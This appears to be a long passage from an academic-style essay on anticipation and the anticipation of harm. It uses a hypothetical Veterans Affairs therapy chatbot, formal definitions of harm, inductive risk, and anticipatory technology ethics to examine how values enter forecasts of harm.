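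A third practice is performance. In June 2001, twelve former senior officials in the United States played the National Security Council in an exercise called Dark Winter, which began with the release of smallpox in shopping malls in three cities. Five journalists took part in a mock press conference. Anderson, following the anthropologist Andrew Lakoff, reports that the participants were shocked by how unprepared the country was, and that their experience then served as testimony in congressional hearings. The officials' alarm at a fictional attack gave legislators a reason to spend money.

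Logics are ways of justifying and guiding what people do. Anderson compares three: precaution, preemption and preparedness. Their differences are easiest to see when all three apply to the same threat. Suppose a new strain of bird flu is killing poultry and has infected a few farm workers, but nobody knows whether it could spread between people.

Precaution means acting on an already identified threat before the damage becomes irreversible, even though the science is uncertain. A government taking this approach might cull infected flocks and close live poultry markets. It would have to ask whether these measures were proportionate to the danger, because farmers would lose their income over an epidemic that might never have reached humans.

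Preemption intervenes before a threat has taken a definite form, and it does so by starting something new. Anderson's examples include creating new viruses as part of disease control. In the bird flu case, a laboratory might alter the strain found on the farms, making it more dangerous, to learn which mutations would let it spread between people so that vaccine makers could prepare.

Preparedness means accepting that the outbreak may happen and trying to limit the disruption afterwards. Officials following this logic would stockpile antiviral drugs, train extra staff and make sure hospitals still had electricity if many engineers fell ill, though these measures would not make the outbreak less likely.

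These categories overlap in practice. Anderson's introduction describes culling birds as a way to prepare for avian flu, but by the definitions later in the article it looks more like precaution. A health ministry could reasonably cull birds, fund the laboratory and stockpile drugs in the same week, and Anderson accepts that the logics can coexist in the response to a single event.

Anderson does not condemn acting in advance as such, but considers it important to ask whose lives a measure protects, who decides, and which other lives it damages or abandons. These questions are worth asking about the bird flu case, because a family with thirty chickens may lose most of what it owns in a cull that mainly benefits people in distant cities.

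Anderson is less convincing on preemptive war. He argues that the unintended effects of the 2003 invasion of Iraq were "neither failures nor successes", because within a preemptive logic doing nothing is not an option and unintended effects are unavoidable. But the governments that invaded Iraq said they wanted to remove a threat, so anyone can judge the planners by whether that threat grew or shrank.

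### Does the theory explain too much?

Scholars have applied these ideas to so many subjects that their limits seem unclear. *The temporality of uncertainty in decision-making and treatment of severe brain injury* applies Anderson's concept to a rehabilitation ward. Although the catastrophe (the injury) has already happened, the paper argues that the concept is useful because the staff's decisions could expose a patient to another one. Mackenzie (2013), in *Programming subjects in the regime of anticipation*, extends Adams, Murphy and Clarke's idea to software developers who use machine learning in social media. Mackenzie argues that these developers produce the predictions and also come to internalise the regime.

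Each of these extensions is reasonable alone, but a concept that fits an invasion, a vaccine, a hospital ward and a programmer's habits can't explain why people behave so differently in them. It is also unclear whether everyone is discussing the same thing, since *Anticipation in the biosciences and the human right to science* notes that "anticipation" has different meanings in different fields. Bryant and Knight begin *The Anthropology of the Future* by pointing out that their reader already has expectations of the book, may have anticipated how it will fit into a course, may see its potential and may be speculating about its contents. A theory that calls all four attitudes anticipation would lose the differences between them.

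Anderson's article offers a partial reply. Anderson argues that a logic has no typical actor or target, since these depend on context, and that only detailed empirical work can show how the logics operate. On this reading, the theory gives researchers things to look for but isn't meant to predict what they will find. That is a reasonable role for a theory, but it leaves close studies of practice to supply most of the explanation.

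Some of these studies correct the theory. Adams, Murphy and Clarke emphasise how technology raises hopes, but *Sociology of Low Expectations*, a study of biomedical innovation, argues that pessimism and uncertainty also help to keep research going. It borrows a distinction between a "regime of hope", in which a possible cure justifies the effort, and a "regime of truth", in which people invest in what they already know and suspect that most therapies work less well than their promoters claim. Patients may favour the regime of hope and regulators the regime of truth, while a biotech company moves between them.

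*Shifting Expectations of Novel Immunotherapy Treatments in Oncology* finds both attitudes among the staff of cancer services. A research nurse had expected immunotherapy to be a "miracle drug" that would probably replace chemotherapy, but became more cautious after helping to deliver it. A consultant tried to turn the uncertainty into something positive by telling patients that others were doing very well on the treatment. The general theory gives no reason to expect staff to lower some expectations and raise others as they go along. Researchers could check elsewhere whether people who deliver a treatment lose their inflated hopes sooner than people who only read about it.

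*Co-production in the epidemiological clinic* (Gale et al., 2019) looks at how a population statistic reaches an individual through "risk work", the everyday practice of health workers who deal with risk face to face with clients. In the vaccine case, a nurse might have ten minutes to explain a cancer that may develop in thirty years to a mother who is mainly worried about a sore arm. Whether the mother leaves feeling obliged, reassured or annoyed may depend a good deal on how the nurse handles the conversation.

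*The Lived Temporalities of Prognosis* follows Gareth and Maggie, whose lives had been reshaped by an expected early death and who then had to carry on when it did not come. The prognosis had made their future seem fixed, but everyday life gradually made it seem open again. They still had to prepare for problems, but these were now ordinary ones, such as the growing difficulty of going to the toilet. A prognosis can evidently have a great effect on a household without determining everything that people in it do.

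These studies are biased because they look at cancer wards and families living with a prognosis, where hardly anyone can avoid thinking about the future. Researchers who want to know how far the duty to anticipate extends would learn more from parents who put away the letter about the HPV vaccine and forgot about it.

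## Does naming a future harm say which future is wanted?

People who forecast a harm are saying that something may happen and that it would be bad for someone. Evidence can support the first half of that statement. The second half seems to need a view about what is good for people, and some scholars conclude that even a plain list of anticipated harms takes a position on how the future ought to go. Their argument has four steps:

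1. To call an outcome a harm is to say that it leaves someone worse off than they would be in some other situation, the baseline.
2. Anyone who lists future harms therefore has to choose a baseline. They also have to choose whose losses to count, how far ahead to look and how much weight to give each loss.
3. These choices are value-laden, so facts alone can't settle them.
4. A list of anticipated harms therefore carries normative claims about the future.

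*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), a paper on testing AI systems, states the third step most directly. It says that deciding what to test first requires a normative judgement about which harms matter enough to measure. Katzman, Dillahunt and Green (2025) make a similar point about forecasts in *Anticipation Is More Than Prediction*. They think that judging a scenario's likelihood and desirability involves normative and often political choices, and that technical experts tend to overlook this.

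The argument is weakest where it moves from the third step to the fourth. A question chosen because of someone's values can still have a factual answer, as with the observatory engineers' forecast of a sensor's lifetime. So it matters what "carries" means. It could mean that values guide which harms people look for, that "harm" is itself an evaluative word, or that every list of harms implies a whole desired future. These claims differ greatly in strength, and evidence for one may not support the others.

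### A chatbot for veterans on a waiting list

Katzman, Dillahunt and Green use an imagined proposal to show where the choices arise. In it, the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) has a backlog of counselling appointments and wants to pilot a chatbot app for veterans who need mental health support while they wait.

Katzman and colleagues divide anticipation into four stages, which they drew from the literature on futures studies, safety engineering and the governance of new technology. During planning, the team sets the terms of the exercise. During foresight, it describes possible effects of the chatbot and judges how likely and how desirable they are. During action and governance, it reduces the risks it has found and prepares for those it has missed. If the remaining risk is too high, it should consider dropping the project. Finally, the team evaluates how well it carried out the earlier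 stages. Anticipation is more than prediction, so a forecast that proved false because the team prevented the harm counts as a success.

They think people often overlook planning, so they break it into five decisions. The team first decides who will take part. Transgender veterans and social scientists, for example, could point out the risk that the chatbot excludes people because of their identity or responds badly to sensitive topics. Part of the reason to include them is practical, since they may know things the engineers do not. But a meeting has limited seats. If the team gives one to a transgender veteran and none to a veteran without a smartphone, it has judged whose losses it most needs to hear about, even if nobody intended to.

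Next, the team decides what counts as the system. If the system is just the app, the team will look for wrong or dangerous answers. If it includes the counselling service around the app, the team may also foresee that veterans will come to depend on the chatbot and stop taking part in human counselling. A developer might object that attendance at the clinic is the clinic's responsibility, a claim that attendance data could not confirm.

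The third decision is which outcomes to anticipate. Suppose thousands of veterans use the chatbot and the VA cites its popularity to justify cutting in-person services. Katzman and colleagues list this as a risk, but an official who hoped to shorten the queue cheaply might see it as the purpose of the pilot.

The choice of methods also involves values, though it looks more technical. Katzman and colleagues suggest combining workshops for users with red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Red-teaming is good at finding the rare conversation that goes terribly wrong, while a workshop may reveal that veterans don't trust the app with their secrets. Which method finds which problem is largely a factual question. But when money is short, the team also has to make a value judgment about whether missing a rare disaster would be worse than missing a problem that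 disappoints many users.

The last decision is how to respond when something goes wrong. If a veteran tells the chatbot they want to die, the app could alert the police or turn to a form of support that veterans have defined themselves. The police may arrive sooner, but an officer at the door can frighten someone in a crisis, and other veterans who hear about it may stop confiding in the app. Even if the team had good data on both options, it would still have to decide how far it may override a person's control over their own care in order to keep them alive.

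The case is hypothetical, so it can't show that teams who plan this way prevent more harm. But it does make the second step of the argument hard to deny, because a team that refused to make these decisions would still have a particular group of people in the room, considering some outcomes and not others.

### What the chatbot is compared with

Whether the chatbot is better or worse depends on the baseline. Suppose, as an invented example, 1,000 veterans are waiting for a counsellor and 200 of them drop out before their first appointment. With the chatbot, 120 would drop out. In a fully staffed clinic, where nobody waits long, only 20 would. The chatbot would therefore lead to 80 fewer dropouts than today but 100 more than full staffing.

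An official with a fixed budget will probably compare the chatbot with today's service, because nobody has offered to pay for more counsellors. A veterans' organisation may compare it with full staffing, because it believes the country owes veterans prompt care. They can agree on every figure and still disagree about whether "more veterans drop out" belongs on the list of harms.

In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) define harm formally in a way that allows for this kind of disagreement. They give each outcome a utility, a score between 0 and 1 for how good it is for the person affected, and they set a default utility for comparison. An action harms someone if the outcome scores below the default and if taking that action, rather than some alternative, caused that outcome rather than a better one.

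Beckers and colleagues give the example of tipping. In the United States, a diner who leaves no tip harms the waiter, who depends on tips and almost always gets one. In a European country where nobody expects a tip, the same diner does no harm. The causes and utilities can be identical in the two restaurants, and only the default differs. Beckers and colleagues regard it as a feature of their definition that people can disagree about the default. They accept that anyone who calls something a harm must therefore justify both the utilities and the default.

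In another of their examples, a hospital uses an automated system that spots brain tumours better than doctors do overall, but it misses an operable tumour and the patient dies. The family compares this with what would have happened if a human had made the diagnosis. The hospital replies that using the system is the best policy, and that the fair comparison is with the other outcomes possible under that policy.

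The verdict can also depend on which alternatives the model includes. Beckers and colleagues imagine a self-driving car eight seconds from hitting a stationary car. Its driver, Bob, is supposed to get ten seconds to take control, so the car steers into the safety fence without alerting him, and he is hurt. If the only other option was to hit the stationary car, the manufacturer can say that Bob escaped something worse. Bob says the car should have warned him, because he could have swerved around the obstacle. Similarly, if the VA compares the chatbot only with an unassisted queue, readers of its analysis won't see that it turned down the option of hiring counsellors.

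Researchers face the same choice in clinical trials. In 2025, a team at Dartmouth published a randomised trial of Therabot, a generative AI chatbot for therapy. According to the editorial *Forensic Violations and Therapeutic Shortcomings in the Use of AI Chatbots*, Therabot significantly reduced symptoms of depression compared with a waiting list. A waiting list is the right comparison for deciding whether to offer the chatbot to people who would otherwise get nothing, but it doesn't show whether those people would do better with a therapist.

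An agency spokesperson quoted in *John Oliver Raises Alarm on AI Chatbots as Experts Warn of Risks* (2026) said that people should not use chatbots in place of trained counsellors, and so seems to have been comparing chatbots with therapists. This is consistent with the Therabot result. The article also quotes Harold Kudler, a psychiatrist who has worked with veterans for many years, as saying that many service members like tools that feel private and free of judgement. The veterans' organisation assumes that a fully staffed clinic is the better alternative, but this may not be true for some of these service members.

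Even "compared with today" is ambiguous. If the waiting list is growing, 260 veterans might drop out next year without the chatbot, which would make the chatbot 140 better instead of 80. In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) start from what they describe as the most widely accepted definition of harm, that an action harms a person if they would have been better off without it. That definition favours comparing next year with the chatbot to next year without it. But they, too, allow other defaults, such as a placebo when testing a drug, or standard clinical practice when judging whether a doctor was negligent.

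### Whose losses count, and for how much

Suppose that 60 other veterans also lose some of their sessions because their counsellors must spend time reviewing the invented chatbot's conversations. If each of these losses counts for as much as a dropout, the chatbot is still an improvement on today, because it prevents 80 dropouts. It becomes worse than today once each loss counts for more than 4/3 of a dropout.

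That seems a lot, because losing a few sessions is usually less bad than leaving care altogether. It could be justified if the 60 are more seriously ill, so that a missed session puts them in greater danger, or if taking care away from someone is worse than failing to provide it.

Richens and colleagues express the second idea as a number, λ, which they call harm aversion. A planner requires 1 + λ units of benefit for every unit of harm, so a planner with λ = 0 trades them one for one. Suppose a veteran who misses sessions loses half as much as one who drops out. The total harm is then 60 × 1/2 = 30, and the planner will reject the chatbot only if (1 + λ) × 30 is more than 80, which means λ must be greater than 5/3. A clinical trial could help establish the figure of 1/2, but it could not show what λ ought to be.

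Totals can also hide who suffers. Richens and colleagues describe a disease that kills half of untreated patients. A mild drug cures 60 per cent of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom survive anyway. A harsh drug cures 80 per cent and kills the other 20 per cent. With either drug, 800 out of 1,000 patients survive, but the harsh drug kills 100 people who would have lived without treatment, while the mild drug kills no one. Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically prefer the mild drug.

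The chatbot might likewise persuade 100 veterans to stay in the queue and put off 20 others so badly that they give up on the VA. Comparing totals would show only an improvement of 80, while comparing individuals would also count those 20 people as harmed. Finding them would be very difficult, since nobody can watch the same veteran wait both with the chatbot and without it. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) notes that such comparisons are never observable, and it treats the choice between assessing harm in aggregate and for each individual as normative.

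The time span also matters. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) discusses delayed harms, which can build up from decisions that each look trivial. It cites evidence that a single rent-setting algorithm may have contributed significantly to higher housing costs across the United States. In the invented pilot, the VA might leave counselling posts vacant because the queue looks shorter, so that a service that was better in its first year is worse by its fifth. A planner who looks only one year ahead will miss this, though there may be a good reason to stop there, since forecasts usually get less reliable with distance. But forecasting can't settle how much the veterans of five years from now should matter compared with those waiting today.

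### Do values guide the search for harms?

There is good evidence for the mildest of the three claims, that values guide which harms people look for. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care* cites a systematic review that found only two of numerous trials explicitly monitored adverse events. Newer studies have begun to correct this, but many trials still measure users' satisfaction or symptoms without systematically tracking harm, so they are likely to miss cases where a chatbot made someone worse.

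The way researchers search can also favour harms that already have a name. Shelby, Rismani and colleagues reviewed 172 articles and frameworks to build the taxonomy in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022). Their search terms included "allocative harm" (unfair distribution of resources) and "representational harm" (which includes demeaning portrayals of social groups). They chose these terms because machine learning researchers already used them widely, and both became main categories of the taxonomy. The team also followed citations and looked at reports from outside academia, which should have reduced the problem. They acknowledge that any taxonomy draws attention to some issues over others.

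People with different priorities foresee different harms. *Governing AI Proactively* (Katzman, 2025) describes workshops in which members of Detroit's food sovereignty community discussed scenarios such as a city dashboard for tracking food data. Participants foresaw that new technology could reduce farmers' autonomy and repress cultural farming practices, and they kept asking who would make the decisions, and for whom. Security testers examining the same dashboard would probably not have reported any of this. The difference may come from the participants' experience of farming as well as their values, and the workshops could not separate the two. *A Taxonomy of Design Futures Processes* (Mauri, Bozzon and Colombo, 2026) also finds that the people involved in such exercises, and the kinds of futures they produce, affect the scope of the ethical discussion.

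None of this makes the items on a list normative. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, considered the similar argument that science depends on values because scientists have to choose which problems to study. He agreed that science depends on values but found this argument "utterly too frail". The standard answer was that scientists choose a problem before they start investigating it, so the choice isn't part of their method. In the same way, a tester may look for missed suicide warnings because she cares about veterans, but whether the chatbot misses them is a matter of fact. A competitor who wanted to ruin the chatbot's reputation could run the same tests and get the same count.

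The choice of what to look for can still have serious consequences. Katzman and colleagues propose that regulators should decide whether a harm was "reasonably foreseeable" by examining how the developers went about anticipating it. Under such a rule, a company could not escape liability just by saying nobody had thought to check. They admit that the standards regulators would use are an open question.

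### Is "harm" an evaluative word?

"Twelve veterans will stop attending" is a statement of fact. "Twelve veterans will suffer harm" adds that something bad will happen to them, which might be false if some stop because they have recovered. The invented example assumed that every dropout was a loss, but a real clinic would have to check.

This claim doesn't depend on the first step of the argument, which philosophers dispute. On one rival account, a state is a harm if it is intrinsically bad for the person, whatever would have happened otherwise. Someone born with chronic pain could suffer harm in this sense, even though they have never been better off. This account needs no baseline, but "intrinsically bad" is no less evaluative than "worse". Beckers and colleagues quote the philosopher Ben Bradley, who calls the notion of harm "a Frankensteinian jumble" and wants to replace it with better-behaved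 notions. If planners replaced it with deaths and missed appointments, they could list these without making a value judgement, but they would still need one to explain why anybody should want fewer of them.

Sometimes people disagree about whether a thing is a harm at all. *SHAPE* (2023), a framework for judging when it is ethical to influence people, gives the example of "safe spaces". Some people see them as protection from psychological harm, while others think they do harm by limiting what people can learn. *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine* (Sarvet and Stensrud, 2023) calls avoiding harm an uncontroversial aim in medicine, but finds that the precise definition of harm is disputable and that the choice of definition affects decisions. With the two drugs, for example, a doctor who counts only deaths has no reason to prefer the mild one.

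Deciding whether to count a danger that came to nothing as a harm also takes a judgement. *Good intentions, unintended consequences* mentions the drunk driver who happens to get home safely. A similar case is a chatbot that would have given a suicidal veteran terrible advice if one had used it during the pilot. Some people would count that as a harm, and others would say that nobody was worse off.

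So the word "harm" is evaluative, but it commits the speaker to less than the argument's fourth step suggests. If the VA's analysts say that the chatbot would harm 60 veterans, they haven't said that the VA ought not to launch it. The manufacturer in the self-driving car example can admit that the car harmed Bob and maintain that this was justified. To draw a conclusion about what the VA ought to do, the analysts also need the premise that people have some reason to avoid causing harm. Nearly everyone accepts this premise, which is probably why it is easy to overlook. With it, a list of harms gives reasons against certain outcomes, though other reasons may outweigh them.

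### Does a list of harms imply a whole desired future?

The book review *Anticipation-informed design by Mihai Nadin (2022)* (Shin and Shin, 2025) comes close to the boldest of the three claims. It describes the book's approach to anticipation as normative because the approach is concerned with "what kinds of futures design practices enable, foreclose, or legitimate". This is plausible for design, since a department that builds a chatbot instead of a clinic makes some futures easier to reach and others harder. But someone can name a harm without building anything or having a view about what to build.

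People with opposed ideals often agree that death and injury are harms. Suppose the VA asks two people to list what could go wrong with its chatbot. One wants the government to run all health care for veterans, and the other wants to close the VA's clinics and give veterans money for private treatment. Both will list a suicide after bad advice, and probably a leak of medical records. They can write the same list while wanting different futures, so not every list of harms implies a whole desired future.

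Their agreement doesn't make the list free of values, because two people can share a value judgement. Their agreement also has limits. If the chatbot led fewer veterans to use public clinics, one of them would call that a harm and the other might call it progress. Beckers and colleagues point out that people disagree about whether a doctor who ends the life of a patient in great pain causes harm, so not everyone counts even death as a harm in every case. The objection still succeeds, because one shared list is enough to refute a claim about every list.

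People also want things from the future that a list of harms leaves out. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) examines the idea that AI safety research is about reducing harm from AI. It observes that questions of power and legitimacy do not fit naturally into the language of harm reduction, and that work on helping people flourish falls outside it. A veteran might object to the chatbot because the VA never consulted veterans about it, even if it harms nobody.

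How much a list of harms and benefits leaves out depends partly on the reader's moral theory. *Ethics Readiness of Technology* describes how people commonly reason that a new technology is desirable if its consequences are. People who reason this way could find such a list nearly complete. But a reader who thinks it is wrong to let a patient believe a chatbot is a person, even if the patient recovers faster, will find that the list omits the main problem.

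A list can even mislead readers about what its author wants. Chan and colleagues note that a person can campaign for a ban on certain uses of AI while also researching how to reduce the harm from them in case the campaign fails. Someone who read only the research might think its author had accepted the technology.

A list of harms does reveal a desired future in one kind of case, where the baseline is itself an ideal. The harms are then the ways a proposal falls short of that ideal. If a veterans' organisation compares every plan with a clinic where nobody waits, readers can work out a good deal about the clinic it wants, though not what it thinks about taxes or the size of the army.

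The Detroit workshops show that people need more than a list of harms to decide which future they want. Participants wanted community cooperatives to govern new technology, with members rather than investors making the decisions. Someone else with the same fear for farmers' autonomy could have asked for stricter laws. According to Katzman, participants favoured cooperatives in part because legal regulation alone had often failed Detroit's Black community.

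### Can a forecast of harm be purely factual?

A forecaster could try to avoid the problem by leaving out the word "harm". The forecast "With the chatbot, 120 of these 1,000 veterans will drop out" is true or false regardless of what anyone values. If the VA's analysts published only statements like this, it seems they could leave the value judgements to other people.

Rudner gave the classic reason for doubting this. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how serious a mistake would be. People would want much stronger evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is not defective. Philosophers call the danger of such mistakes inductive risk. Rudner saw the same judgement in the thresholds that statisticians use. Testing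 at the 5 per cent level means accepting a one-in-twenty chance of reporting an effect when there is none, and the choice of that level does not follow from any mathematical theorem.

Suppose the analysts have to say whether the chatbot raises the risk of suicide. Suicide is so rare that they would learn very little from a pilot with 1,000 veterans. If they require strong evidence of danger before raising the alarm, they may leave a dangerous app in use, but if they require strong evidence of safety, they may withhold a helpful one from people who have no other support. They need a view about which mistake would be worse before they can choose a standard.

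In *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, Douglas recalls that philosophers once separated the context of discovery, in which scientists come up with ideas, from the context of justification, in which they test them. They hoped to keep at least the testing free of values. Deciding to look for missed suicide warnings doesn't threaten that hope, because the decision belongs to discovery, but inductive risk does, because it affects when the testing is good enough.

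The analysts might respond by reporting a probability instead of a verdict, such as a 7 per cent chance that the chatbot raises the suicide rate, and letting officials decide what to do. Rudner anticipated this too. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability is accepting the hypothesis that the probability has that value, and so must still decide whether the evidence is strong enough. But a person can be 7 per cent confident of something without having accepted a second hypothesis about their own confidence, just as someone can be in doubt without first concluding that they are in doubt.

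In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele agrees with critics that the argument is flawed, but defends its conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers. Part of the defence concerns how these scientists have to report their results. For example, if the VA's paperwork allows only "low", "medium" or "high" risk, an analyst who estimates the risk at 7 per cent has to choose one of the three, and it would be irresponsible to choose without considering what officials will do with the answer.

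Inductive risk therefore brings values into the decision to assert a forecast, at least when an adviser has to give a verdict. It doesn't turn the forecast into a claim about what ought to happen or allow analysts to accept it because they like it. The statement that 120 veterans will drop out is true or false regardless of what anyone values or how the analysts decided they had enough evidence to make it.

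Values do guide which harms people look for, and "harm" is an evaluative word, though calling something a harm gives only a reason to avoid it. The claim that every list of harms implies a whole desired future is false. Rudner wanted scientists to be precise about their value judgements, and the VA's analysts could follow this advice by writing the baseline next to each item. The official and the veterans' organisation could both agree that "sixty veterans will lose sessions that they have today" and that "100 more veterans will drop out than in a fully staffed clinic", but they would still disagree about whether to launch the chatbot. Tech Policy Press' *We Need Political Philosophy for Mental Health Chatbots* argues that a central problem with such tools is whether the institutions that govern them are legitimate enough to decide whose risks matter.

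## Can a technology be judged before anyone knows how it will be used?

The VA's analysts knew what their chatbot was for, but scientists working on a new kind of sensor or computing method may have little idea what other people will build with it, so they can't say who will gain or lose. They could wait to find out, but David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that a technology is easy to change only while it is young, before people know its effects. By the time they know them, so much else depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

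Voice-controlled home speakers illustrate this dilemma. When they existed only as sketches, an engineer could have changed the design to keep all recordings inside the house. But nobody knew whether people would put one in their bedroom, or what they would say near it. Researchers could study these things once millions of households owned a speaker, but by then the manufacturers had built data centres and other products that relied on sending recordings over the internet.

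Collingridge advised keeping technologies flexible so that people could correct their mistakes later. *Ethics Readiness of Technology* objects that designers would then have to foresee which parts will need changing, so they would still face the original problem of prediction. For example, a software update can make a device delete old recordings, but it can't add a switch that physically disconnects the microphone.

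Other scholars have tried to make early judgements more reliable. The philosopher Jim Moor argued in 2005 that ethical problems multiply as a technology spreads, because more people use it in more ways. He urged ethicists to start work before that happens. Brey's *Anticipating Ethical Issues in Emerging IT* (2012) follows this advice and starts even earlier, at the research stage, when there may be no devices to examine.

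### One technology at three levels

*Anticipatory Ethics for Emerging Technologies* (Brey, 2012) describes a generic approach and a forecasting approach to judging a technology early. In the generic approach, an ethicist considers only the issues that will arise however people use the technology. For example, engineers knew early on that any nuclear power station would produce radioactive waste, so people could discuss the waste before anyone had designed a particular reactor. In the forecasting approach, an ethicist predicts particular devices and uses, then asks what might be wrong with them. An ethicist might forecast that doctors will use tiny particles to deliver drugs to one part of the body, and consider how patients could give informed consent.

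The generic approach is more reliable, but it can miss the most important issues. Brey thinks the issues inherent in nuclear technology are probably less important than those raised by nuclear weapons and nuclear energy. Brey's method, anticipatory technology ethics, therefore uses both approaches and examines a technology at three levels. The technology level concerns a set of techniques, regardless of what people make with them. The artifact level concerns the devices and procedures that people make. The application level concerns how particular people use a device in a particular setting.

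Brey applies the method to ambient intelligence, meaning surroundings with built-in computers and sensors that respond to people's presence and behaviour. At the technology level, Brey draws on the computer scientist Marc Langheinrich, who in 2001 identified four features that matter for privacy: ubiquity, invisibility, sensing and memory amplification (the ability to record and recall far more than a person could). A system with these features is likely to collect information about people who don't know it is there, whether it is in a car or a hospital ward.

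At the artifact level, ambient intelligence might produce a machine that recognises emotions, which would raise a privacy problem wherever it was used because of what it can do. A thermostat that only senses whether a room is occupied raises a much smaller one. At the application level, a problem can come from who is using the device. A device that asks its users to approve its decisions may suit most adults, but a young child using the same device can't give informed consent.

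Brey would ask different people about what might exist at each level. Engineers can explain the technology itself. To forecast artifacts and applications, ethicists should consult existing studies and a wider range of experts, including historians, sociologists and marketing specialists. Even science fiction can suggest a device, as long as someone checks whether it is plausible.

The ethicist compares these forecasts with a checklist of values, grouped under harm, rights, justice and well-being. A word like "privacy" is too vague for this, so Brey turns each value into a checkable condition. If privacy means that people control access to information about themselves, the ethicist can ask whether residents will be able to see and delete what the house has recorded. The ethicist then judges how serious each problem is and which values conflict. A sensor that monitors an elderly man at night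 invades his privacy, but it may also call for help when he falls.

Later events roughly test this example. The forecasts that Brey cites for the home include fridges that buy food by themselves and stereos that choose music to suit the mood of the room. Two years later, Amazon launched the Echo, a voice-controlled speaker. In 2023 the company agreed to pay $25 million to settle US government charges that it had kept recordings of children's voices for years and failed to honour parents' requests to delete them. An ethicist could have foreseen this problem without foreseeing the speaker, by considering the amplified memory of such systems and children's inability to consent. This is encouraging for the method, although finding the right warning in an old paper is easy once the harm has happened.

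A harder problem with the checklist is that moral standards may change along with the technology. Marianne Boenink, Tsjalling Swierstra and Dirk Stemerding had proposed writing scenarios that include such changes. People who grow up surrounded by microphones may care less about being recorded, so an ethicist who applies today's standards might protect them from something they don't mind. Brey replies that such scenarios only describe the likely controversies and how people will probably settle them. The public may overlook an important problem because the technology is hard to understand, or argue furiously because of a misunderstanding. Brey is right that predicting a moral view doesn't justify it, but a checklist of values that are widely accepted now doesn't show that future people would be wrong to care less about privacy.

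### What a scenario leaves uncertain

Forecasts of devices and their uses often take the form of scenarios, short accounts of what could happen. *Anticipatory Ethics and the Role of Uncertainty* (Nanayakkara, Diakopoulos and Hullman, 2020) compares writing a scenario to building a statistical model, using the example of deepfakes (synthetic video or audio of real people) in an election. Scenario writers first decide what to include, such as the candidates, the motives for making a deepfake and how it could spread. They then estimate how each of these behaves and generate scenarios from the resulting picture of society.

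Epistemic uncertainty is a lack of knowledge that somebody could in principle obtain. If the team assumes that true stories spread faster online than false ones, its scenarios will be wrong, because research has found the opposite. The team can reduce this uncertainty by reading such research or by asking people who have run for office how online harassment affected their campaigns.

Ontological uncertainty is uncertainty about whether the model includes the right things. A team that leaves out social media can't anticipate a deepfake spreading there, even if its other estimates are good. In January 2024, New Hampshire voters received phone calls that imitated President Biden's voice and urged them not to vote in the primary. A team that had considered only online video would have missed the possibility of such calls. People from other fields can point out omissions, but nobody can be sure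 that the model is complete.

Aleatory uncertainty comes from chance. Luck may partly determine whether a particular deepfake goes viral, and no amount of research beforehand will change that. Separating this kind of uncertainty from the kind that research can reduce discourages researchers from treating all their ignorance as bad luck. If they say that nobody could have known, a reader can ask whether they tried to find out, for example by calling a political candidate.

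Nanayakkara and colleagues also classify disagreement about what counts as a bad consequence, such as which definition of fairness to use, as ontological uncertainty. This seems misleading, because two people could know exactly how a satirical deepfake would affect an election and still disagree about whether it was acceptable. Their disagreement would come from different values, so adding to their model of the world would not resolve it.

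The team's interests can also affect the scenarios. Nanayakkara and colleagues note that researchers have an incentive to expect good results from their work and many choices about whom to consult and what to ask. They suggest that researchers explain how they arrived at their scenarios, so that readers can judge how much they left out.

### Preparing without predicting

Daniel Barben, David Guston and colleagues developed anticipatory governance with a focus on nanotechnology, the manipulation of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules. It combines foresight about several possible futures, public engagement, and the integration of social scientists and humanities scholars into laboratory work. Its purpose is to build a capacity to manage new technologies while people can still change them, rather than to make accurate forecasts. Similarly, a hospital that practises fire evacuations will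 probably cope better with a flood nobody predicted.

Responsible innovation gives anticipation a similar role. In 2013 Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten described this approach to governing research as having four dimensions: anticipation, reflexivity, inclusion and responsiveness. A company designing a smart speaker would anticipate by imagining what could happen when it records a visitor. It would be reflexive if its engineers examined their own assumptions, such as the belief that everyone in a home wants the same conveniences. Inclusion would mean consulting others, such as cleaners who work in homes with the speakers. Responsiveness would mean changing the product or its direction as a result, since the company could otherwise discuss visitors' privacy and still launch the speaker as planned.

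The predictive, explorative, strategic and critical modes of anticipation each make it easier to question a different part of such a project. In the predictive mode, the company estimates how many homes will have a speaker in five years. People who work in anticipatory governance and responsible innovation tend to avoid this mode for new technologies, because it can make the future seem settled when it is still open.

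In the explorative mode, the company might ask about effects, such as what the speaker could do to family life, or about the project's purpose, such as what kind of home people would like. The strategic mode is useful for planning but tends to take the goal for granted, so a team working out how to get a speaker into every bedroom by 2030 is unlikely to ask whether it should do so.

Scholars also call the critical mode "critical-hermeneutic", because it involves interpreting what people say about the future. An analyst might study an advertisement for a smart home that predicts what its residents want, and ask who is paying for the advertisement, who does the housework in it and why none of the residents disagree. The analyst doesn't have to guess about the future, because the advertisement already exists. But studying it won't show whether the smart speaker's recordings are secure, so somebody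 still has to consider what the device might do.

### "If" and "then"

In *If and Then*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2007) argues that ethicists pay too much attention to imaginary devices. He criticises debates about nanotechnology and human enhancement in which a speaker raises a remote possibility and then treats it as something people must deal with now. For example, it is reasonable to say that if scientists could ever stop ageing, people would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was like murder. It does not follow that anyone who doubts the research today is complicit in murder, because nobody has shown that the treatment is possible.

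Appeals to a trend can have the same effect. Nordmann quotes draft minutes of a workshop on brain–computer interfaces. In 2002, immobilised patients could transmit 2 bits of information a minute through such a device, and four years later they could transmit 40, about five letters. According to the minutes, "a similar rate of progress" might make communication as fast as speech by 2020.

Extending the two figures doesn't give that date. If the speed had kept rising by the same amount each year, patients would have reached about 170 bits a minute in 2020, or about 22 letters. If it had kept multiplying by 20 every four years, they would have matched ordinary speech by about 2013. The forecast depends on how a reader interprets "similar" progress.

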